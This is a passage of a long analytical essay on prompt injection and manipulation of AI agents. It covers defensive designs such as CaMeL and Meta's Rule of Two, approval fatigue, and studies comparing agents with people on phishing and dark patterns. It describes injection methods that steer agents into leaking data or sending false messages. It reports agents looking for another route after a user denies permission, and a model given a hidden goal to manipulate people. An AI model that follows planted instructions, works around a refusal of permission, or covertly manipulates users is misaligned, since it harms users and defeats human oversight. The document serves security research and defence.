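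If a developer hosts the model, an attacker's practice runs pass through its servers, where the developer may notice them. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its products. But anyone can download a model whose weights are public and practise on their own computer, where the developer sees nothing. The identical-copies argument is therefore strongest for widely used open models that businesses seldom update.

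### Higher costs for each failure

Schneier's examples of manipulation in 2024 included a car dealer's chatbot that someone had tricked into selling him a car for $1. Companies have since given agents access to mailboxes, files and payments. A successful injection once just produced a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which Schneier co-wrote, that prompt injections have also grown over three years from isolated tricks into multistep attacks that resemble malware.

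These powers can cancel out gains in resistance. Suppose that better training cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 10% to 1%, and that the company, reassured, raises the limit on payments the agent can approve from $50 to $5,000. If each successful attack takes the full amount, the expected loss per attempted attack rises from $5 to $50, even though attacks succeed one-tenth as often.

This is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't show that models are gullible. Companies decide how much power to give an agent, and they can give it less. Evidence of large losses was also thin when sceptics last assessed it. In Mint's *Why AI systems may never be secure*, Willison said, "We've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this." Schulhoff likewise knew of no really damaging cases, partly, he thought, because companies had deployed few agents and those agents were limited.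 He also thought that most businesses had little to fear, since a chatbot with no access to data or tools can't do much harm. Both men were describing an earlier stage of deployment, so their remarks are weak evidence about losses now.

A model's failures might also do more harm than a person's, even if the model failed no more often, because safeguards designed for people may not catch them. When a reader asked in 2024 how anyone could trust a human assistant who can be tricked, Schneier replied that it matters whether people and AI systems make the same kinds of mistakes. People have had millennia to learn what goes wrong with human assistants. An accounts department that requires two signatures on a large cheque guards against a familiar kind of error or fraud, but it may have no check against a mistake no employee would make, such as following an instruction hidden in white text on a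 white page.

### What OpenAI and Schneier concede

Some of the companies working hardest on safeguards agree that the risk will not disappear. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission carries some weight because it concerns OpenAI's own browser agent. But OpenAI compared the problem with scams and social engineering on the web, which nobody has solved either, and said it was optimistic about materially reducing the real-world risk. Its statement is therefore compatible with its later forecast that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a person.

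Schneier has become a little more optimistic about defenses. In August 2025 he wrote in Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 2% of the time against its new Claude Opus 5. Schneier responded in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

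That was a real concession, but a smaller one than it may look. Schneier had already written in 2024 that developers were getting better at making models resistant, and that individual attacks were easy to prevent once someone had publicised them. In the July post he still maintained that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", and presented this as something "we know". A reader objected that the paper he linked to was about jailbreaks and did not prove this about injection. An essay Schneier wrote with Raghavan six months earlier supports the objection, because in it they said they didn't know whether anyone could build an immune model with a single channel.

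Schneier did not revisit the claim that models are "far more gullible than people". The results he quoted compared models only with other models, so they could not show whether the claim was true.

He and Raghavan also give practical advice that doesn't depend on settling the general case. They suspect that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. For the drive-through, they would choose fast and secure, with an agent trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager. A restaurant could do this today, but it would give up having an agent that can handle whatever a customer asks.

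## The case for limiting what a manipulated agent can do

OpenAI explains how it protects its agents by comparing them to a shop worker who can give refunds. The shop expects some customers to lie. A customer may claim that an earlier refund never arrived, or threaten harm if he doesn't get one, and the worker, whether a person or a model, will sometimes give in. The shop gives the worker rules, but it also runs software that caps refunds and flags likely phishing. Even if a customer fully deceives the worker, he can't get more than the cap.

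People who hold this third view assume that some manipulation will succeed and try to limit the damage. They don't have to settle how easily models can be manipulated or whether training will fix the problem, which may be why OpenAI and Schneier both give this kind of advice despite expecting different things from future models.

If a shop caps the size of each refund, the most it can lose is that cap times the number of refunds a worker can approve before anyone checks. With a $50 cap, a clerk who can approve 40 refunds in a day can lose the shop at most $2,000, but an agent that can approve 10,000 can lose it $500,000. The shop therefore also needs a limit on the daily total. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls a person would need in the same job. That is a good start, but an agent that works faster than a person may need tighter controls.

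### Sources, sinks and links

OpenAI combines this comparison with source-sink analysis, a method from traditional security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For an email assistant, every message from a stranger is a source, and the ability to send data to a website is a sink. Blocking all messages from strangers would make the assistant much less useful, so restricting the sink usually makes more sense.

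An agent can leak private data just by opening a link. A web address can contain information, which the site's owner can read in the server's logs. An attacker can therefore steal a user's private details by persuading an agent to open an address that contains them, even if the agent never mentions them in the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted websites is not enough to prevent this. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

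OpenAI's defence, Safe Url, checks the exact address instead. A separate program scans the public web, much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. An address it has already recorded is therefore unlikely to contain this user's secrets, and the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try something else, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the address.

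This check is attractive mainly because it doesn't need to recognise the lie that fooled the agent. But it can also interrupt useful requests. On a help page, OpenAI describes a link that could help a user find a car while also revealing to the car-search service that he lives in London. Safe Url also can't guarantee that a page is truthful or that a site won't try to swindle the user directly.

### Three dangerous properties

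Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users that an attacker could use an agent to steal data if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Users often create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers, and then no single supplier can protect them.

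Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties in any session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

The last property is broader than Willison's, because an agent that deletes files can do harm without sending any data out.

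Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no private data. Or the assistant could read the whole inbox but send mail only to trusted recipients, unless a person has checked the draft. Each choice makes the assistant less useful. An assistant that reads only messages from trusted senders will miss one from a new customer, and an assistant that needs approval for every new recipient will keep interrupting its user. Meta concedes that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, will be hard to fit within the rule.

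These two ideas dominate practitioners' thinking about agent security, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which summarises a 2026 report from the security organisation OWASP.

### Planning before reading

A developer can put all three properties in one system if no single model has them all. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, makes the plan and uses the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

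Google DeepMind built on this idea in a 2025 system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from DeepMind's paper, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

An ordinary agent would read the notes and then decide what to do next, so an attacker who had planted text in them could give it a different task. With two models, the privileged model writes the plan before either model reads the notes. The plan has five steps: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. Planted text can't add a step, but it can still corrupt the third by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The system would then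 follow the plan and send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL addresses this weakness by having the privileged model write its plan as a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Since the address came from the notes, the interpreter labels it untrusted. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow mail only to addresses the user already trusts. If the address is not among them, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

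The labels can also record who may read a piece of data. If the attacker changes the document's name instead of the address, a policy could stop the assistant from sending Bob a salary file he has no right to see, but not from sending him the wrong one of two files he may read. Asking the user has limits too. If Bob is a new contact, the question will look much the same whether the address is real or forged, and a user who checks the address against the notes will find that it matches.

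Other designs are simpler and stricter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The simplest agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A support chatbot of this kind could do little more than give a customer a link to his last order or send him to the page for changing his password. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building narrower ones.

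### What the protection costs

DeepMind's researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to text planted to divert them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent assigns tasks to others, and tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

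The remaining successful attacks all worked because the coordinating agent copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, which then treated that text as if it came from its user. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, no attack succeeded.

Models varied widely around that average. Without CaMeL, attacks worked against GPT-4.1 36.1% of the time and never worked against GPT-5.5. Such designs may still be needed as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fall for stronger, adaptive attacks, and they cite a large competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model. CaMeL's guarantee against added steps doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

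This approach depends on the software working correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in how CaMeL tracks untrusted data. Suppose a program changes a value only if an untrusted message contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the value stays the same and keeps its trusted label, even though it now reveals that the message lacks the word. Commercial products have had cruder flaws. Help Net Security describes one in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers exploit a list of automatically approved commands, and another in OpenAI's Codex that let the agent's output redefine the boundary meant to contain the agent. Developers can at least patch flaws like these.

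The protection also makes agents less useful. On a second test, made up of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL cut the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. A normal agent that finds an unexpected result can try something else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that result.

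Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose more performance under this protection, since they normally decide each click after seeing the effect of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a plan in advance with a branch for each situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the protected agent completed 62 of 109 tasks when it had five attempts at each, but only 31 on the first attempt. The paper's main claim, that the design keeps "up to 57%" of leading models' performance, relies on the five attempts. Both studies include researchers who worked on CaMeL and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much it reduces performance.

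A less rigid design may keep the agent more useful. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes but gives it short summaries and reference numbers in place of sensitive data. Every external action goes through a separate program, which carries it out only if it exactly matches a request approved under the policy. In an AgentDojo test with GPT-4o mini, this design cut attack success from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. That loss is modest, but Ma and Schmid were testing their own system on an old, small model.

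Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he has trouble thinking them through. A small business is unlikely to do better, so it matters a lot whether developers supply sensible defaults.

### Deception that stays within the limits

Even a perfectly enforced plan doesn't stop an attacker from using an agent to deceive people. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. An attacker who plants text in the calendar can't add a recipient or a new action, but can change the contents of the email. The boss then receives a false message from an employee he trusts, even though the assistant followed its plan.

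Foerster and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with screen-reading agents. The agents' plans often included a step for closing cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could send an agent to an attacker's site. The attacker only had to supply a false reason for an action the plan already contained. Extra checks by other models helped against some versions of the attack, but attacks could still get past them.

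A series of permitted steps can also add up to something the user has forbidden. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text gets the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so only someone who knows what went into the report can see the problem.

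A program can trace where a file's contents came from, but it can't easily check a customer's claim that a parcel arrived broken. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls protecting decisions that rely on such claims "judgment integrity" and considers it the least developed part of agent security. Developers can't protect these decisions by hiding the untrusted text from the model, because that text is the evidence the model has to judge. A refund agent, for example, has to read customers' complaints to decide which refunds to give.

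Limiting an agent's tools doesn't prevent harm that requires no tools. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the answer is dangerous, and developers have to rely on safety training and classifiers to prevent it. An injection can also make an assistant give its user false information. Meta lists misinformation as one of the lower-consequence outcomes that the Rule of Two doesn't prevent, but the consequences may be serious if the user acts on a false answer about a medicine or an investment.

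### Users who approve everything

Most of these designs pass the difficult cases to a person. After enough requests for permission, people tend to approve them without reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Fatigue can affect experts too. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Reports of failures can't show how often automatic approval is harmless, but these do show why a user's consent may mean very little.

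Even people who aren't tired approve harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Another group saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and a sentence describing the combined effect, and approved 24.2%. The fuller display also made people slightly less willing to approve legitimate requests and raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. Over a long day, the extra effort could tire them.

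Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving people more information. A plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the study was too small to establish that arranging them better helped further. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues had software block whatever their monitoring program flagged or could not assess. Harmful actions by one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Where a program can check the rule, it may be better not to ask the user.

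Developers have found ways to ask users for permission less often, such as running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can work freely because it can't reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that a sandbox cut permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. A sandbox keeps the limit outside the model, but it works only if someone has set it up correctly.

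Another way is to let a language model approve actions on the user's behalf. Claude Code's "auto mode" does this and is now the default on several plans, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. An automated reviewer doesn't get bored, but an attacker may be able to deceive both it and the agent, so it is closer to a classifier than to a spending cap. Researchers have designed permission systems with firmer rules and fewer interruptions, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it reviewed often left users to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they could barely control.

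Even a careful refusal may not stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that agents often look for another way to reach the same goal after a user denies permission. That is helpful if the user objected only to the method, but not if he objected to the goal. The paper suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is reversible, so that people can save their attention for mistakes they can't undo.

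### Whether this closes the gap

A refund cap doesn't make a model harder to fool, so it doesn't help close the gap if that means people and models are fooled by the same lies equally often. CaMeL is a partial exception, because the whole system can ignore a planted command that the quarantined model inside it would have followed. But the system is still about as easy to deceive about whether a parcel arrived broken.

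If closing the gap means that a manipulated model does only as much harm as a manipulated person, limits can help a great deal. They work best against harms that a developer can foresee and prevent with a fixed rule, such as "no refund over $50." "No refund to liars" would not work as such a limit, because the agent would still have to judge who is lying.

The same distinction applies to people. An accounts clerk who needs a second signature on large payments is no better at spotting fraud than one who doesn't, but her employer is harder to rob. Schneier and Raghavan count managers and approval procedures among the drive-through worker's protections. If they compare that worker with an unsupervised model, some of the difference they find is due to the manager. A fair comparison would test both alone or both with the same procedures.

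However, procedures may cost more with an agent. A clerk can usually tell which cases are odd enough to take to her manager. An agent that can't has to refer every case that looks at all odd, and someone has to review them. A company that bought the agent to save on staff will be tempted to raise the cap instead.

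## How well people resist, and how models compare in the same tests

Schneier and Raghavan's claim about gullibility compares how often people are fooled with how often models are. Researchers have measured both rates, but seldom in the same test. There is more evidence about people, because companies have long sent their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks.

### How often phishing works on people

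How often people click a phishing link depends heavily on the email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment on spear phishing, or phishing tailored to a particular person. Of the people who received control emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails an AI system wrote on its own, and 56% for emails it wrote with human help. The experiment could therefore be cited as evidence that people are cautious or that they aren't, depending on which figure is quoted.

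*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar test in a large educational organisation. Some of the emails were made to look like messages from a supervisor. The model's emails worked about as well as those written by people, and sometimes better.

Training people to spot phishing doesn't reliably help. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. They tested "embedded training", a common practice in which anyone who falls for a simulated email is given a lesson. It did not make employees more resilient, and it sometimes had side effects that could make them more susceptible. One reason may be overconfidence, which *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) identifies as a possible result of such training. That paper also notes that recent studies contradict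 each other on whether the training works.

Hierarchy training made GPT-5 Mini much harder to attack, while embedded training had no comparable effect on these employees. This slightly supports the view that better safeguards could make models as hard to manipulate as people. But embedded training gives people a lesson after a mistake, which is a much weaker treatment than reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far people could improve.

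The employees were better at detecting phishing as a group. When Lain and colleagues used their reports of suspicious emails as a detection system, the company could spot new phishing campaigns quickly, the workload was acceptable, and employees kept reporting for a long time. One suspicious employee can therefore protect colleagues who would have clicked. This works because people don't all fall for the same emails. If a company's AI agents all ran on the same model and the same email deceived them all, none of them would report it.

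The most recent evidence on people comes from *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026), which covered how much personal detail makes a phishing email more believable. The researchers collected job details from 180 working adults in the United States and had GPT-4o write phishing emails for each of them at four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the highest a coworker and a shared project. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of the emails at the lowest level and 43.0% at the highest.

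These are stated intentions, so they don't measure how often people would click in a real inbox. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, which should have made them warier than usual, but clicking would have had no consequences for them. About 93% had said they were somewhat or very confident that they could detect phishing, yet across all four levels, participants chose to open the link 36.9% of the time.

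The participants' explanations help show how people catch a lie. Of 62 comments about whether email was the right channel for the message, 58 gave the channel as a reason for suspicion. One participant would normally have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams, and another would have expected a phone call. Most comments about the action the email requested also expressed suspicion. This supports Schneier and Raghavan's argument that people draw on context from outside the message. But relying on context can also mislead people, because emails that matched a participant's real work tended to seem more convincing.

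### Dark patterns as a shared test

These click rates can't be compared with an agent's attack success rate, because the agent would have faced different messages. Dark patterns, website designs that manipulate human customers, allow a more direct comparison. Researchers can give an agent the same task on the same website, for example one that ticks an expensive option in advance. This manipulation is mild compared with fraud. The victim usually loses some money or personal data, and the manipulation doesn't involve impersonating someone such as the victim's boss.

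Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 700 web tasks that each contained a dark pattern, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. In one type of task, a user asks for a bouquet costing less than $30, and the shop has already ticked premium shipping. An agent could always avoid the pattern and still complete the task. Each agent attempted every task ten times, and the researchers recorded how often the pattern worked, whether or not the agent completed the task. When they removed the patterns from the generated websites, all six agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, so the patterns caused most of the failures.

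On the generated websites, the dark patterns worked on agents 59.6% to 78.5% of the time, depending on the agent, and on people 31.0% of the time. On the real websites, they worked on agents 55.0% to 71.4% of the time and on people 33.4% of the time. The 200 human participants had the same instructions as the agents and did not know that the websites contained dark patterns.

The gap between people and agents was largest for social proof, or claims about what other customers think or do. These worked on people 17.7% of the time and on agents between 60.0% and 94.1% of the time. The gap was smallest for "sneaking", which includes hidden add-ons. On these tasks, OpenAI's o3 model, running in an agent program called Browser Use, failed slightly less often than people (50.0% against 54.5%). Participants completed 600 generated tasks, balanced across six categories, so the human figure for sneaking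 probably comes from about 100 attempts. Chance could easily produce a 4.5-point difference in a sample of that size, so this is weak evidence that any agent did better than people.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026; not the team that trained GPT-5 Mini on the instruction hierarchy) found a very different result. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, while the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The researchers wrote a browser extension that adds dark patterns to the live pages of 55 consumer websites, and created 313 tasks. Twenty-nine people each did between 10 and 20 tasks in what they believed was a simulated shopping experiment, and 25 of them assumed that the patterns came from the websites themselves.

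Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference between people and agents, but this doesn't prove they were equal. The study could have missed quite large differences on particular patterns. For example, when a website had selected an option in advance, people avoided it 44.1% of the time and the weakest agent only 13.3%, yet this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study would very probably have detected an overall gap as large as the one in DECEPTICON.

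### Why the results differ

SusBench and DECEPTICON found almost the same results for people but very different results for agents. The patterns worked on people 32.5% of the time in SusBench and 31.0% or 33.4% of the time in DECEPTICON. DECEPTICON's generated patterns worked on GPT-5 70.8% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the patterns in SusBench. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the rates were 75.6% and 36.2%, and for Claude Sonnet 4 they were 68.3% and either 34.0% or 37.6%, depending on the software around it. Model age can't explain the difference, because both studies tested the same three models.

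The human samples don't seem to explain it either. Guo and colleagues' participants were young, well educated and used to online shopping, with a median age of 25. Earlier research they cite found older and less educated consumers more susceptible to dark patterns, so these participants may have been more careful than the general public. If so, the comparison would have made agents look worse in SusBench, yet they did better there.

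Task design is a more likely explanation. In SusBench, agents avoided fake social proof at least 92.6% of the time, about as often as people did. In Guo and colleagues' example, the fake claim accompanies a free trial offer, next to a button marked "No, thanks". An agent whose user wants something else can decline the offer without considering whether the claim is true. DECEPTICON includes tasks such as buying the "best" air fryer, where a claim about a product can look like relevant evidence. Agents may be good at ignoring distractions but bad at weighing false claims that are relevant to their task. That would fit the 2025 email attack on ChatGPT, which worked by making the harmful step look like part of the task.

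The software around a model also affects how well it resists manipulation. Guo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in two programs. Anthropic's own program gave the model only a picture of the screen, while Browser Use also gave it a list of the page's elements. The model avoided 93.1% of pop-up advertisements with Browser Use and 65.5% with the picture alone. The pop-ups had a close button designed to be hard to see, but Browser Use drew a box around it. With advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, the model did worse in Browser Use, avoiding 46.7% of them compared with 83.9% with the picture alone, apparently because the box Browser Use drew around the button sometimes left out the word "Advertisement" above it.

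The same model can look more or less gullible than people depending on how its developer shows it a web page. People avoided 86.2% of the pop-ups and 60.0% of the disguised advertisements. In both cases, they did better than one version of the agent and worse than the other. Some of these weaknesses might be easy to fix, since a developer could include the missing label without retraining the model.

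Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and neither included GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to ignore planted commands, but that training won't necessarily help it notice a box that a shop has ticked in advance.

### Do more capable models do worse?

Cuvin and colleagues argue that dark patterns work better on more capable models. They base this on giving the same tests to models of different sizes and on letting models reason for longer. If they are right, this is a problem for OpenAI's forecast about maximally intelligent models.

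The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models. Dark patterns worked more often as the models grew, from 38.5% of the time at 3 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) to 73.7% at 72 billion. The 38.5% figure comes from the paper's main text, while an appendix gives 43.8%.

However, the smallest model reached the user's goal on only 11.7% of tasks, against 38.6% for the largest. A model that fails before it reaches the checkout can't fall for a trick there. In another experiment, Cuvin and colleagues gave a model called GLM-4.5V only the coordinates of the clickable elements on each page. Dark patterns worked on it just 6.7% of the time, but it completed none of its tasks, so the low rate doesn't show that it was hard to manipulate. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that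 the agents that performed best were the most vulnerable, which may have the same explanation.

Gemini 2.5 Flash became easier to manipulate when Cuvin and colleagues gave it a larger reasoning budget. With up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning, dark patterns worked on it 57.7% of the time and it reached the user's goal on 38.5% of tasks. With up to 16,384 tokens, the patterns worked 71.2% of the time and it reached the goal on 26.9% of tasks. Greater competence can't explain the increase in manipulation, because the model also became worse at its tasks.

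In one task, the user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the model to buy a particular one before it disappeared. With little room to reason, the model dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and later chose a different air fryer. With more room, it closed the pop-up but then reasoned that the ad might be a clue to the product's quality, and bought the advertised one.

But this effect doesn't seem to be general. OpenAI's o3 fell for 67.2% of patterns at its lowest reasoning setting and only slightly more, 70.2%, at its highest. Among the four models that Cuvin and colleagues ran in the same simple agent program, GPT-5 did best and the older GPT-4o did worst. These results are good evidence that more intelligent models aren't automatically more resistant, but they don't show that intelligence makes models easier to manipulate.

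A safeguard made more difference than the choice of model. Cuvin and colleagues added a second model that looked for dark patterns and told the agent what to avoid. This cut the patterns' average success rate from about 75% to 46%, and their success rate against GPT-5 from 70.8% to 39.4%. With this safeguard, GPT-5 was not far from the human rate of 31.0%, though the people had no help. Describing dark patterns to the agent in advance helped less.

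### When a person watches the agent

Having a person supervise an agent might combine the strengths of both. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 22 people and 16 tasks, each on a mock website with a different dark pattern. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of the agent at work. Letting the video play counted as approval, and they could pause it or skip the task if they disagreed.

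Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped on 14 of the 16 tasks, but the avoidance rates they report rose on ten, stayed the same on four where everyone had already avoided the pattern, and fell on two. Each rate came from about 11 people, so one person's choice could shift it by nine points.

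Some of the improvement came from participants abandoning tasks. They often stopped the agent when it did something they hadn't expected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This protected them but left the task unfinished. Participants were also slightly less aware of manipulation when supervising the agent. They reported noticing no dark pattern 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

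In an earlier round of tests without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask its user about the other five, which included a pre-ticked consent box and a confusing question about sharing data. Those five tasks account for more than 90% of the failures under supervision. On average, supervisors avoided the pattern on 54% of these tasks, compared with 33% for people working alone. Getting an agent to ask at the right moment therefore solves only part of the problem, because its user may well give the wrong answer.

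People and agents also failed for different reasons. People skimmed, or accepted an unnecessary registration form because they were used to such forms. Some agents noticed the trick and carried on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both recorded that a website had already ticked a box for sharing information, and left it ticked. In another task, the website added a duplicate item to the shopping cart. Seventy per cent of the people working alone avoided the extra purchase, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate and paid for it. It looks like these agents lacked the interruption reflex that Schneier and Raghavan say models don't have. Yet Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent avoided the extra purchase, so not all agents had this weakness, even in 2025.

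### Why a fair human baseline is hard to build

Ersoy and colleagues built a set of mock websites called TrickyArena and found that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. The reviewers who accepted their paper for a security conference pointed out that the study had no human baseline. They wrote that the result would perhaps be less concerning if people fell for the same patterns at roughly the same rate.

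Ersoy and colleagues agreed that a human baseline would help, but said they couldn't take one from earlier research because the patterns, websites and situations were different. They were right to be cautious about comparing their 41% for agents with the human rate of about 31% in DECEPTICON. Rates for agents alone ranged from 32% to 79% across SusBench and DECEPTICON, so much or all of the ten-point gap could come from the websites rather than from agents being worse than people at resisting.

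Ersoy and colleagues said that to measure their own human baseline, they would need participants who matched the population in education, age, employment and internet use, and would have to hide the study's purpose without making anyone suspicious. They left this for later work. Such a baseline is hard to measure because people who know a study is about manipulation will look for it, and people shopping with pretend money and an invented address may be more careless than they would be at home.

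Researchers also have to decide what counts as resisting. Someone who finds a website irritating may leave. Tang and colleagues counted leaving as avoiding the pattern, and told the agents that they could stop too. Guo and colleagues excluded attempts in which the person or agent never responded to the pattern. Either rule is defensible, but an agent that gives up easily would look safer under Tang and colleagues' rule.

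Whether an agent is as hard to manipulate as people could depend on which people it is compared with. OpenAI wants users to be able to trust its agent as they would a security-aware colleague, which is a higher standard than the average participant in an online study. A shopper deciding whether to delegate his shopping should compare the agent with himself, and a company replacing its accounts clerks should compare the agent with those clerks working under their normal procedures.

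Nationality may also matter. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to influence people in Britain, the United States and India. In 22 of 24 comparisons, the results in India differed significantly from those in one of the other two countries. This suggests that a baseline from one country may not hold in another, although the study tested persuasion in conversation, not dark patterns.

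### How AI changes the human baseline

Even a well-built baseline for human resistance can go out of date, because attackers can use AI on people too. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI's influence on people with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some then talked with the model for at least five exchanges, during which it had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Others read cards that favoured one side.

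In one version of the experiment, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. On policy and finance, the model in both versions generally changed people's views more than the cards did. On health, the results were mixed, and the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

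The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies about policy when instructed to, and in 8.8% when not. It was no more effective on policy with those instructions than without them, so ordinary argument may explain much of its effect. The experiment shows that a model can change what people believe and sometimes what they do. But participants had little to lose beyond a small bonus, so it doesn't show that a model could persuade a clerk to empty an account.

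The comparison with cards also does not show that a model is more dangerous than a human swindler. On that question, Akbulut and colleagues cite other experiments, in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. In the phishing experiment, AI emails did as well as those from human experts, which also suggests that automated attackers can match skilled people, probably at a much lower cost per victim.

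As such tools spread, people may become easier to deceive in practice without becoming more gullible. Suppose a certain kind of fraud works on 30% of employees and 40% of AI agents, and better AI-written messages then raise the rate for employees to 40% while the rate for agents stays the same. The agents would then be as hard to manipulate as the employees, but the company would be losing more money than before. A rate for people measured against last year's attacks is therefore a poor standard for this year's models. A fair test would have to use the same attacks on people and models at about the same time.

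## Whether attack success rates have fallen

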